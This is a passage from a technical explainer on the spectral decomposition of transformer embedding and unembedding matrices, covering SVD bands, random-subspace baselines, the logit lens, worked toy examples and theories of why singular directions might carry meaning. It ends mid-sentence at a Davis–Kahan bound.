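# Spectral decomposition of transformer embedding spaces, and whether its subspaces have distinct semantic roles

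## What is decomposed, and how

Spectral decomposition of an embedding space splits the vectors inside a language model into perpendicular directions and ranks those directions by how widely the vectors spread along them. The usual method is singular value decomposition, a standard matrix operation. Researchers have applied it to transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Several have claimed that particular directions, or groups of neighbouring ones, have recognisable roles, such as carrying word meaning or word frequency, steering attention, or deciding between two likely words. The ranking depends only on the sizes of numbers in a matrix, so any match between a rank and a meaning must be shown with other evidence.

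### From token to prediction

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the Llama 2 models have 32,000. The embedding matrix holds one row of numbers per token in the vocabulary, and the model starts by looking up the row for each token in the input. The length of a row is the model's width, $d$, which is 1,600 in the largest GPT-2 and 5,120 in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

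The vector then passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). At each layer, the model holds one vector of length $d$ for every token position, called the hidden state. The layer computes an update from the hidden state and adds it back in. The hidden state at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel in which one layer writes into a subspace and a later layer reads from it.

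Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. It adds to the vector at each position a weighted sum of vectors computed from that position and the ones before it. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", a large weight from "it" to "chicken" lets attention add information about what the pronoun refers to to the vector at "it". The rest of the layer, a small feedforward network (MLP), works on each position separately.

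Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. Rotating the whole space, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged (normalisation steps complicate this slightly). So there is no general reason to expect the 412th coordinate of a hidden state to mean anything. This is much of the appeal of singular value decomposition, whose directions rotate with the space, so its results don't depend on the coordinates that training produced.

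After the last layer, and after a normalisation step that rescales the vector, the unembedding matrix turns the hidden state into predictions. It too has one row per token. The logit of token $t$ is the dot product of its row $w_t$ with the hidden state $h$, so the whole list of logits is $\ell = Wh$. The softmax then converts logits into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\ell_s}}.$$

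Adding the same number to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits affect them. The loss on a piece of text is the average over positions of $-\log p_t$, where $t$ is the token that comes next. Training adjusts all the matrices to reduce this loss, which is equivalent to raising the probability the model assigns to the training text.

### Three different objects

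"The spectrum of the embedding space" may come from decomposing the embedding matrix, the unembedding matrix, or a sample of hidden states. The sample is a table of hidden states recorded at some layer, with one row for each token position in a collection of text.

The two matrices are weights, so they stay fixed once training ends. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) observe in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* that a relation found in them is relevant to every input. A table of hidden states, however, depends on the input texts, the layer recorded, and the positions kept, so a different corpus can give different leading directions for the same model.

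Some models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which is called weight tying. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 tie their matrices, while DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 keep them separate. The smaller Qwen3 models also tie them, but those with 8 billion or more parameters don't. The decompositions of the two matrices are the same in a tied model, apart from choices about normalisation and centring, but can differ greatly in an untied one.

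In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the input and output embedding matrices match in models that don't tie them. In an untied version of OLMo-1B, an open model, the cosine similarity between a token's input vector and its output vector averaged 0.012, about what unrelated vectors would give. The average rose to 0.440 after the rotation that best aligned the two matrices, and to 0.574 after the best linear map. For Pythia-2.8B, another untied model, the three figures were −0.001, 0.456 and 0.518. The rotation result matters most here. If the two matrices differed only by a rotation, their singular values would be equal and each singular direction would rank the tokens in the same way, so a finding about one matrix would transfer to the other. The average after rotation would then be 1, far above the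 0.44 measured for OLMo-1B.

The mismatch arises because the embedding and unembedding matrices have different roles. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which multiplies the embedding directly by the unembedding. At best, this model can approximate how often each token follows each other token. Its input vector for "Barack" should therefore produce a high logit for "Obama", but doesn't need to resemble the output vector for "Barack". In deeper models the layers do most of the prediction, but the two matrices still have different roles. When Elhage and colleagues normalised the two matrices, stacked them and decomposed the result, they found some dimensions that both matrices used and others that only one used.

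Lopardo and colleagues compared the tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B and found that the tied matrix is more like an output matrix (0.719 after the best linear map) than an input matrix (0.525). The two versions were trained on different editions of the data, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean, but GPT-Neo and Pythia show the same ordering. Someone who decomposes the "embedding matrix" of a small tied model is therefore probably looking mostly at output geometry.

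The embedding and unembedding spectra also differ in practice. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, decomposed both matrices of the Llama 2 models. In the 13B model, the unembedding has one singular value far above the rest, whereas the largest singular value of the embedding is only about twice the next. The 70B model builds up a large vector at the first token, which serves as an attention sink (a token that absorbs attention when a head has nothing useful to attend to). That vector lies among the directions with the smallest singular values in the unembedding, but not in the embedding, so the claim that the model stores this signal at the bottom of the spectrum is true only of the unembedding.

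### Singular values, bands and projectors

Take a matrix $W$ with $n$ rows, one per token, and $d$ columns, with $n$ larger than $d$. Singular value decomposition writes it as

$$W = USV^\top.$$

$V$ is a $d \times d$ matrix whose columns $v_1, \dots, v_d$ are perpendicular vectors of length one in the space of hidden states. $S$ is diagonal and holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_d \ge 0$. $U$ has $n$ rows, and its column $u_i$ holds each token's score on direction $i$. Because $Wv_i = \sigma_i u_i$, a step of length one along $v_i$ moves the logits in the pattern $u_i$, by a total distance of $\sigma_i$.

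Equivalently, $v_1$ is the direction that $W$ stretches most, and each later $v_i$ is the direction it stretches most among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The squared singular value, $\sigma_i^2 = \sum_t (w_t \cdot v_i)^2$, is the sum of the squared projections of all the token rows $w_t$ onto $v_i$. Each token counts once however often it occurs in text, so a rare fragment of code has the same weight as the word "the".

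Principal component analysis subtracts the mean row of a matrix from every row, then finds the directions of greatest variance in turn. These directions are the columns of $V$ in the singular value decomposition of the centred matrix, and the variance along each is $\sigma_i^2/n$. They match the directions from decomposing the original matrix if its columns already average to zero, but otherwise they may differ. Centring the unembedding doesn't change the model's predictions, because subtracting the same vector from every row shifts all logits by the same amount. However, the choice of centring and scaling can change which directions rank highest.

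Because $d$ is in the thousands, researchers group the directions into spectral bands, which are runs of neighbouring singular vectors. Cancedda uses twenty bands of equal size, a number that is merely convenient, and *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) does the same. Each band therefore holds 5% of the directions, or 256 in Llama 2 13B. The top band has the largest singular values and the bottom band the smallest.

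Put the singular vectors of a band side by side in a matrix $V_b$. The projector

$$P_b = V_b V_b^\top$$

takes any vector and returns the part of it that lies in the band. Projecting twice does nothing further, and the parts from all twenty bands add back up to the original vector. A spectral filter keeps some of these parts and drops the rest. To remove a single band from a hidden state, for instance, one computes $h - P_b h$. Some experimenters leave zero in the gap, while others fill it with the average value of the component over many texts, which is a gentler operation.

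The band's share of variance is the sum of $\sigma_i^2$ inside the band divided by the sum over all directions, so it depends only on the matrix. The share of a particular hidden state $h$ that falls in the band is $\|P_b h\|^2 / \|h\|^2$, which also depends on $h$. A band with a tiny share of the unembedding's variance can therefore hold most of a hidden state's squared length, as it does for the attention-sink vector in Llama 2 13B.

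### The random-subspace baseline

If removing a band of 256 directions raises the loss, the band might be special, or removing any 256 directions might have the same effect. The standard check is to repeat the measurement on random subspaces of the same dimension.

For squared length the expected result is known in advance. Fix a vector $x$ in $d$ dimensions and draw a random set of $d$ perpendicular axes. The squared coordinates of $x$ along these axes add up to $\|x\|^2$ whatever the draw. No axis differs from any other before the draw, so each squared coordinate averages $\|x\|^2/d$. A random subspace spanned by $k$ of the axes therefore holds, on average,

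$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Qx\|^2 = \frac{k}{d}\,\|x\|^2,$$

where $Q$ is its projector. For 256 directions out of 5,120 that is 5%. In so many dimensions individual draws stay close to the average, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 percentage points, so a band that holds 12% of some hidden state is well outside what chance gives.

A random subspace also holds $k/d$ of the decomposed matrix's total variance on average. The top band must hold at least that much, because the method selects the directions with the most variance. Finding that the top 5% of directions carry far more than 5% of the variance therefore shows only how steep the spectrum is. The random baseline is informative when we measure something the decomposition didn't optimise, such as the loss.

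If a band holds more of the hidden state than a random subspace of the same dimension, removing the band changes the hidden state more, so a larger rise in loss is expected. To control for this, Xu draws eight random subspaces for comparison and rescales each random change to the length of the band's change. Cancedda compares with parts of a random orthogonal basis, matched only in the number of dimensions. Both baselines are reasonable, but they test different things, so a band can stand out against one and not the other.

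### The logit lens

The unembedding matrix is normally applied to the final hidden state, but it can also be applied to earlier ones. The blogger nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT* and called the method the logit lens. One takes the hidden state after, say, layer 20 of 48, normalises it, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, and looks at which tokens get the highest logits.

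The results were surprisingly readable. The earliest layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and the model's final prediction often appeared well before the last layer. In the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the correct word after "model with 175" is "billion". The intermediate prediction was "million", and the final prediction was a comma.

Written in terms of singular directions, what the lens computes is

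$$Wh = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot h)\,u_i.$$

The logit lens multiplies each component of the hidden state by its singular value. A component in the bottom band therefore barely affects the lens's output, even if it has a large effect on later layers. Cancedda's work started from this limitation, and nostalgebraist had already warned in the original post that the lens shows only part of what the activations contain.

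The lens also assumes that middle layers use the same directions for the same purposes as the last layer, which is often false. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose and colleagues got no plausible predictions from the lens on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and they propose learning a correction for each layer first. A singular direction of the unembedding therefore has a much less clear meaning in the middle layers than at the final output, where it corresponds to a pattern over the logits.

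### An example with four tokens

A model of width two with a vocabulary of four is small enough to work through by hand. Let the unembedding rows be

- cat: $(3, 1)$
- dog: $(3, -1)$
- Paris: $(-3, 1)$
- Rome: $(-3, -1)$

Both columns sum to zero, so centring changes nothing and principal component analysis agrees with singular value decomposition. The columns' dot product is $3 - 3 - 3 + 3 = 0$, so they are perpendicular and the singular vectors are the two coordinate axes. The squares in the first column sum to 36 and those in the second to 4, so the singular values are 6 and 2. The first direction has $36/40 = 90\%$ of the variance and the second has 10%.

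The token scores are $u_1 = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ and $u_2 = (\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$. The first direction separates the animals from the cities, so someone who saw its top and bottom tokens might label it "animal versus place". The second groups cat with Paris and dog with Rome, and has no obvious meaning.

Let the final hidden state be $h = (2, 0.5)$. The logit of cat is $3 \times 2 + 1 \times 0.5 = 6.5$, and the other logits are computed the same way. The table lists them and shows what happens when a filter removes either direction.

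| Hidden state | cat | dog | Paris | Rome | Probability of cat | Loss if cat comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 0.5)$, intact | 6.5 | 5.5 | −5.5 | −6.5 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| $(2, 0)$, second direction removed | 6 | 6 | −6 | −6 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| $(0, 0.5)$, first direction removed | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.37 | 1.01 |

Without the second direction, the model still predicts an animal but gives cat and dog equal probability. That direction holds only about 6% of the squared length of $h$, whereas a random direction in the plane would hold 50% on average, yet it alone determines the choice between the two likely tokens. Experiments on the final hidden state would have to test whether real models also encode such choices in their smallest directions. If the next token had been dog, the same filter would have lowered the loss from 1.31 to 0.69. Because the change in loss on a single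 text is weak evidence, experiments report averages over many texts.

The example also shows that the ranking of directions depends on which object is decomposed. Suppose the texts are all about pets, and their final hidden states are $(2, 2)$, $(2, 1)$, $(2, -1)$ and $(2, -2)$. The first coordinate never varies, so principal component analysis gives the second direction 100% of the variance and ranks it first. The same direction ranks last in the decomposition of the unembedding, and both rankings are correct because they describe different objects.

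### What it would take for a band to have a role

Here, a role is a stable function or kind of information that a subspace carries and the model uses. Claims that a subspace has a role come in three strengths, which papers do not always distinguish.

**The band contains information.** This means that the band's part of the hidden state is enough to work out some property of the text or the token. The usual tests are correlations and probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a label from a vector. In the four-token model, the second coordinate differs between cat and dog, so it contains that distinction. This is a weak condition, because a probe can often recover a coarse property from a subspace of 256 random directions as well. The random baseline therefore matters even here.

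**The model uses the information.** Suppose the example had a third coordinate, with a zero in every row of the unembedding, and the hidden state's third entry were 1 when the text uses British spelling and −1 when it uses American. A probe would identify the spelling without error, but the coordinate would not affect the logits because its singular value is zero. The Bau Lab's course notes make the general point that what a probe finds may not reflect how the model does its own task. In *Interpretability*, Minneker (2026) separates representational evidence, such as probes, from causal evidence, such as patching. Patching replaces part of a hidden state with the same part from another input to see what changes. Spectral filters also provide causal evidence.

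The effect of intervening on a direction depends on the layer. At the final hidden state, a direction whose singular value in the unembedding is zero is certainly unused. Ten layers earlier, an attention head might read the spelling coordinate and raise the logit of "colour" over "color", and the spectrum of the unembedding would not show this.

**The band serves one function that other bands do not.** Phrases like "the semantic subspace" or "the frequency directions" imply this claim, which requires the most evidence. The other bands must contribute much less to that function, or nothing at all, and the band itself must not serve many other functions. Establishing this requires running the same measurement on every band and on random subspaces, and also measuring effects other than the expected one.

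Kozlowski and colleagues show that a direction can carry meaning and affect a model's answers without having an exclusive role, even when it is chosen for its meaning. They defined 28 directions by pairs of opposites, such as kind and cruel, rather than by variance ranking. The positions of 301 words along these directions in the embedding matrices of Gemma-3 models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 with human ratings, so the directions contain some information about meaning. Shifting a word's embedding along one direction changed the model's answers about that word, which is evidence that the model uses the direction. But shifting "winter" towards beautiful also made the model more inclined to call it kind, and such side effects generally grew with the cosine similarity between directions.

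Singular vectors are perpendicular to one another by construction, but this doesn't imply that their semantic roles are separate. In the four-token model, cat and dog differ only along the second direction, and so do Paris and Rome. Whether that direction has one role or two depends on how a role is defined.

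## Theory: why training might put meanings into singular directions

The loss used to train a language model has no term for singular vectors or meaning. If particular singular directions match meanings, the match must come from the statistics of text and from how gradient descent (the repeated small adjustment of weights that lowers the loss) turns those statistics into matrices. Several theories describe how this could happen, but they all cover models much simpler than a transformer, and they make different predictions about the leading directions.

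### Decomposing word counts

The oldest version of this idea is latent semantic analysis, which uses no neural network. Deerwester and colleagues published it in 1990, and Landauer and Dumais took it up in 1997. The method starts with a table of how often each word (row) occurs in each document (column), then applies singular value decomposition and keeps only the largest components. "Doctor" and "physician" may rarely share a document, but they appear among the same other words, so their rows end up close together in the reduced space.

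word2vec, an algorithm from 2013, learns its vectors by prediction instead. Training raises the dot product of two words' vectors when the words occur near each other and lowers it for randomly paired words. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that, apart from some reweighting, the dot product that minimises this loss is the pointwise mutual information of the pair,

$$\log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j},$$

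where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. The value is positive when two words occur together more often than chance. word2vec therefore factorises a co-occurrence matrix that it never builds.

This result is exact only when the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the matrix has non-zero singular values, and practical models have far fewer. With fewer dimensions, word2vec does not simply keep the matrix's largest components. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, using 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. Vectors built from the largest components of the mutual-information matrix solved 8.4% of a standard set of analogy questions, while word2vec solved 68.0%.

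### One component at a time

Karkada and colleagues closed the gap by simplifying the loss itself. They expanded it around zero and kept terms up to the fourth power of the weights. The new loss has a different target matrix,

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

Like mutual information, $M$ measures excess co-occurrence, but its entries stay between −2 and 2, whereas mutual information falls to minus infinity for words that never occur together. A model with $d$ dimensions learns the top $d$ eigenvectors of $M$, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. (For a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, these are the singular vectors.) This model solved 65.1% of the analogies, close to word2vec's score.

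The model picks up these components in order of size. The mathematics behind this goes back to Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, who in 2013 solved the learning of deep linear networks. These multiply their input by two or more matrices with no nonlinear step in between. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) notes that such networks can represent only linear maps, yet a hidden layer changes how they learn dramatically. Suppose the data contain a mode (one singular component) of size $\sigma$, and the network currently reproduces it with strength $s$. For two layers, squared error, perpendicular inputs and small, suitably aligned starting weights, the strength follows

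$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2s(\sigma - s)$$

in suitable units of time. The factor $\sigma - s$ is the remaining error. The factor $s$ appears because the gradient of each layer contains the weights of the other, so a weak mode grows slowly however large its error. With a single layer that factor is missing, and all modes approach their targets at the same rate. With two, starting from $s = 0.001$, a mode of size 6 reaches half its strength after 0.72 units of time and a mode of size 2 after 1.90. As the starting weights shrink, the waiting time becomes proportional to $1/\sigma$.

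In 2019 Saxe and colleagues used this result to model how people acquire concepts. The difference between animals and plants involves more items and more properties than the difference between mammals and fish, so it tends to have the larger singular value, and the network learns it first.

When word2vec is trained on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, its leading components look like broad topics. The words nearest the first include "jones", "scott" and "gary"; those nearest the second include "government", "council" and "national"; and those nearest the third include "adjacent", "located" and "built". Karkada and colleagues label these components biography, government and geography. By component 100, the nearest words ("il", "northern", "di", "worker", "laid") have no visible theme. More abstract relations don't have a component of their own. The difference between "went" and "going" is spread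 over a handful of leading components, plus many that contribute mostly noise.

The derivation assumes small starting weights, very small training steps and one shared matrix for both words of a pair. It also assumes that word pairs are weighted so that every error counts equally. This weighting keeps the components separate. Ordinary word2vec meets this condition only roughly, so its components mix a little. The derivation makes no assumptions about the text itself, but it covers pairs of words, while a transformer predicts from an ordered context that may be thousands of tokens long.

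### From word pairs to next tokens

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extends the argument to models that predict the next token. It starts from a support matrix, $S$, with one row per token of the vocabulary and one column per distinct context in the training data. An entry is 1 if the token ever follows that context, however often, and 0 if it never does.

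Next they centre it by subtracting each column's average from its entries. If 50 of 1,000 tokens can follow a context, the 1s in that context's column become 0.95 and the 0s become −0.05. Like centring the unembedding, this loses no relevant information. The centred matrix $\tilde S$ has the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$.

To connect $\tilde S$ to a trained model, the theory leaves out the architecture and treats each context's final hidden state as a free parameter that training can set directly. Researchers call this an unconstrained features model. If $H$ is the matrix of these context vectors and $W$ is the unembedding, the logits are the product $WH$.

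Long training then separates possible tokens from impossible ones. After "The organism that grows roots is", the loss keeps falling as the probability of "dog" approaches zero, and softmax reaches exactly zero only when the gap between logits is infinite. Getting the odds right between two plants that both occur needs only a finite gap. The logits therefore split into a part that grows without limit and a part that settles down, and after rescaling only the growing part matters. Earlier work by Zhao and colleagues in 2024 showed that this part depends on $S$ alone, and that $W$ and $H$ converge in direction to its singular factors:

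$$W \propto U\Sigma^{1/2}R, \qquad H \propto R^\top\Sigma^{1/2}V^\top,$$

where $R$ is an arbitrary rotation of the hidden space. Strictly, $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ here belong to the growing part of the logits. That $\tilde S$ can stand in for it has a proof only in symmetric cases; elsewhere the support is experimental.

Column $k$ of $U$ contains every token's score on component $k$, and column $k$ of $V$ contains every context's score. Zhao and Thrampoulidis call these columns word analyzer vectors and context analyzer vectors, a term they take from Saxe and colleagues. A token with a large positive score is aligned with the component, one with a large negative score is opposed to it, and one with a score near zero is unrelated to it.

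An invented example with four tokens and six contexts shows the calculation. The table lists the centred entries, with contexts as rows for readability.

| "The organism that … is" | dog | trout | tulip | oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moves | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| has a nervous system | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| grows roots | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| has green leaves | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
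| stays warm-blooded | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| lives in water | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The first of the two components has singular value $\sqrt{4.5} \approx 2.12$ and token scores $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, which separate animals from plants. The second has singular value 1 and scores $(0.71, -0.71, 0, 0)$, which separate dog from trout and give both plants a score of zero. Neither component separates tulip from oak, because the same contexts allow both. By the $1/\sigma$ rule, the model should learn the first component in about half the time it needs for the second.

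The paper's own toy dataset uses the same sentence template with more organisms and attributes, and its centred matrix has six components. The first again separates animals such as "dog" and "shark" from plants such as "apple" and "tulip". Among the animals, the second separates "dog" and "cat" from "trout" and "eagle". Among the contexts, the second component contrasts "stays warm-blooded" with "lives in water" for the animals, and also "grows roots" with "reproduces with pollen" for the plants. It therefore has two interpretations, like the second direction in the earlier four-token model, even though the dataset was built to be simple.

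A real two-layer transformer trained on this dataset learned in the expected order. By epoch 20 (20 passes through the data) it could tell animals from plants, and between epochs 40 and 200 it learned finer groups, such as organisms that live in water. The proof of this ordering requires squared error instead of the usual loss. In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's simulations with the usual loss, the singular values grow without limit but keep their order.

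### Why size need not follow meaning

In the invented example, animal versus plant ranks first because four contexts depend on it. If nine contexts fit only dogs and nine fit only trout, the squared singular values would be 8.5 for animal versus plant and 9 for dog versus trout, so the narrower distinction would come first. The order therefore depends on how many contexts each distinction affects. Broad distinctions usually come before narrow ones because they usually, but not always, affect more contexts.

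Zhao and Thrampoulidis show the same thing in an example with no semantic content. Every context has exactly one correct answer, and half of the answers have $R$ times as many contexts as the rest. The largest singular values, $\sqrt R$, belong to distinctions among the common answers. The distinction between common and rare answers comes next, with $\sqrt{(R+1)/2}$, and distinctions among the rare answers come last, with 1. Reweighting the contexts so that rare answers count as much as common ones leaves the categories unchanged but makes all the singular values equal, so the spectrum no longer ranks the categories and the model learns them all at once.

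This matters for real corpora, where most long contexts occur only once and so have a single observed next token. Short contexts recur and supply the overlapping patterns from which categories can emerge. Zhao and Thrampoulidis make a similar argument about why training on every prefix of a text helps. The share of the spectrum that reflects categories rather than plain counts would depend on the mix of short and long contexts.

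### What happens on realistic text

Zhao and Thrampoulidis cut two datasets, TinyStories (children's stories) and WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles), down to 1,000 tokens and 10,000 contexts each, with two to six tokens per context. At that size they could compute $\tilde S$ and its decomposition directly. They could not interpret single components, because the words that scored highest on a given component formed no category they could name.

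Combinations of components worked better. The signs of a word's scores on the first $p$ components form one of $2^p$ possible patterns, and words with the same pattern form a group. Words within a group are ranked by the sum of their absolute scores. With five to seven components, some of the groups were past-tense verbs, present-tense verbs, prepositions and proper names in the stories, and months, numbers and units in the Wikipedia text. In the stories, positive scores on the first two components picked out verbs, the third component split past from present, and the fifth separated "-ing" forms. Many other patterns gave no coherent group.

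The categories were mostly grammatical, which the authors attributed to the small samples. They also applied the method to GPT-2, where $\tilde S$ takes too much compute to calculate, so they decomposed the unembedding itself. They again found readable groups among the sign patterns of the first four to six components.

This is decent evidence that the leading components together separate kinds of words, but weaker evidence that the singular directions matter as individual axes. Words with similar vectors tend to have the same signs on any set of axes, so a random rotation of the same five directions might also give readable groups. The paper doesn't make that comparison. It does group the words by distance within the same components, using k-means, a standard clustering method, and this also finds past-tense verbs, proper names and numbers. Distances don't change when the axes rotate, so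 the subspace alone seems to be enough to recover these categories.

Theory also gives a reason why one concept might need several components. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the observation that how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. For word-embedding models they prove that such a pattern produces waves. If $x$ is a month's position on a circle, the principal components of the months come in pairs,

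$$\cos x,\ \sin x,\quad \cos 2x,\ \sin 2x,\ \dots$$

with the slowest waves largest. The first pair arranges the months in a circle. The second pair puts January next to July, which sounds meaningless alone but sharpens the position when combined with the first. No single component is "the month direction". The two members of a pair also have equal size, so the data don't fix which direction within their plane comes first, a problem that the next section takes up.

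The same curves appear in the internal representations of large language models, but the evidence there is a comparison rather than a proof. The circle of months also survived in 1,000-dimensional word embeddings after all co-occurrences between months were deleted from the statistics, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also indicate the season. However, these are principal components of the twelve month vectors alone. In a decomposition of the whole vocabulary, the same waves might spread over many components or share components with other concepts.

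### The modes of a language

The support matrix treats a token that follows a context once in a thousand times the same as one that follows it half the time. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) instead use the probabilities in *Towards Spectroscopy*. They follow Chen and Murfet in treating $q(y \mid x)$, the true probability that token $y$ follows context $x$, as a matrix in which common contexts weigh more. They call the singular components of this matrix the modes of the language.

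In their example, a sentence ends in a full stop and is followed by either a capitalised word or a new line. To illustrate with invented numbers, the capitalised word could have probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 in three equally common contexts. The first mode, with singular value 0.71, gives both continuations the same sign and describes what happens on average. The second, with singular value 0.46, gives them opposite signs. The first two contexts have large, opposite scores on this second mode, and the third scores zero because both continuations are equally likely. A leading mode of this kind does not contrast the continuations, whereas Zhao and Thrampoulidis remove the corresponding average by centring.

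Nobody can compute these modes in full for real text, because $q$ is unknown, so Gordon and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of them in Pythia-14M, a small open model with 14 million parameters. For each of 780,000 pairs of context and next token, they estimated how strongly each attention head would respond if that pair became slightly more common in the training data. They prove that this response is a weighted sum of responses to the modes, with weights that depend only on the language, so pairs that involve the same modes should produce similar responses. They found 510 clusters of pairs with similar responses, including logical connectives such as "thus" and "therefore", and opening brackets in mathematical functions.

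The paper only hypothesizes that the clusters come from dominant modes. Even if that is right, the modes are singular directions of the language, and the measurement concerns attention heads. Neither the hypothesis nor the measurement shows that the singular directions of the embedding or unembedding matrix are the same modes.

### A spectrum from frequency alone

A steep spectrum can also arise without any semantic structure. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings*, study what happens to embeddings when a computer stores them at very low precision, and for this they derive the shape of the spectrum from word frequency. They assume that token frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the $k$-th most common token has probability $p_k \sim k^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1. They also assume that all the token vectors $v_k$ have length one and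 are nearly perpendicular. The covariance of embeddings drawn from running text is then

$$\Sigma_{\text{text}} = \sum_k p_k\, v_k v_k^\top,$$

and its $k$-th eigenvalue falls off like $p_k$.

If the vectors are exactly perpendicular, multiplying $\Sigma_{\text{text}}$ by $v_k$ gives $p_k v_k$, so each token's vector is an eigenvector and its frequency is the eigenvalue. The first direction is then the vector for "the", the second is perhaps the vector for "of", and no direction groups related words. Even if every pair of vectors is only almost perpendicular, related words can't lie close together, which rules out much of what the semantic theories describe. The lemma concerns only the size of the eigenvalues, although Huang and colleagues describe the decay as a requirement for encoding meaning.

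The token vectors also cannot all be exactly perpendicular when tokens far outnumber dimensions, so the match between rank and frequency could hold only for the most common tokens. The lemma applies to vectors sampled from text, where common tokens count more. A decomposition of the embedding matrix counts each token once, so perpendicular vectors of equal length would give a flat spectrum. A later section covers measurements of whether the directions in real models follow frequency.

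### Predictions for a trained transformer

Zhao and Thrampoulidis make the most specific predictions. In their limit, $W$ and $H$ share the same directions in the hidden space and the same singular values, so decomposing the unembedding should give the same directions, in the same order, as decomposing the final hidden states of distinct contexts. Real models violate at least two of the assumptions. First, the proof requires at least as many dimensions as tokens, and real models have far fewer. Zhao and Thrampoulidis expect a narrower model to keep the largest components, as happened in a small simulation with three dimensions and squared error. Second, the theory treats context vectors as free parameters, while real models compute them through layers. The theory therefore doesn't cover the middle layers or components that later attention heads use, such as the attention-sink signal in Llama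 2.

It also doesn't cover the input embedding of an untied model. Yao and Xu (2025), in *Probability Signature*, derive how training changes an input vector. In a linear model, the update depends mainly on the distribution of answers to sequences that contain the token and the distribution of the other tokens in those sequences, so tokens with similar distributions receive similar updates. Yao and Xu also trained small networks to add numbers, with separate tokens for the amounts 11 to 20, and the vectors of these tokens arranged themselves in numerical order. This explains why similar tokens get similar vectors, but not why any particular singular direction should have a meaning, since many different sets of axes are compatible with the same few strong similarities.

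Some evidence on timing comes from real pretraining. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) followed the unembedding matrix of the Pythia models through training and found a burst of reorganisation between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through. Simple classifiers then began to recover broad dictionary categories, such as nouns for animals, from the rows of the matrix. This fits the linear theories' prediction that broad categories appear early, but the classifiers used whole rows, so the result doesn't show that the categories arrived in order of singular value or that they sit in the top band. In small models trained from scratch, a higher learning rate for the unembedding alone made it develop earlier, so the timing depends on the training settings as well as the text.

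## What a variance decomposition cannot identify

Even if a model stores meanings as directions, singular value decomposition may return different directions. It calculates its axes from the sums of squares and products of a matrix's columns, and quite different sets of features can produce the same sums.

### Directions with nearly equal variance

The two largest components of the circle of months have equal variance. An axis from January to July, paired with one from April to October, describes the data exactly as well as any other perpendicular pair of diameters. The software still returns one pair, determined by tiny irregularities in the data.

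Near-equality causes much the same trouble. Take a covariance matrix with variances 25 and 24, and add a small disturbance off the diagonal:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 25 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 24 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose two directions have variances 25 and 24, and a disturbance adds a covariance of 0.5 between them. The eigenvectors turn by an angle $\theta$ with $\tan 2\theta = 2 \times 0.5/(25-24) = 1$, so $\theta$ is 22.5 degrees. If the variances are 25 and 4, the same disturbance gives $\tan 2\theta = 1/21$, and the eigenvectors turn by about 1.4 degrees.

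Sampling alone can easily cause a disturbance of 0.5. If the two coordinates are independent and normally distributed, the covariance estimated from 2,400 samples has a standard error of $\sqrt{25 \times 24/2400} = 0.5$. A hundred times as many samples would reduce the standard error to 0.05 and the typical turn to about 3 degrees.

Davis and Kahan proved a general limit on such turns in 1970. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that is easier to apply. Let $\Sigma$ be the true covariance matrix, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, and let $\hat\Sigma$ be the disturbed one. The angle $\theta_j$ between their $j$-th eigenvectors then satisfies

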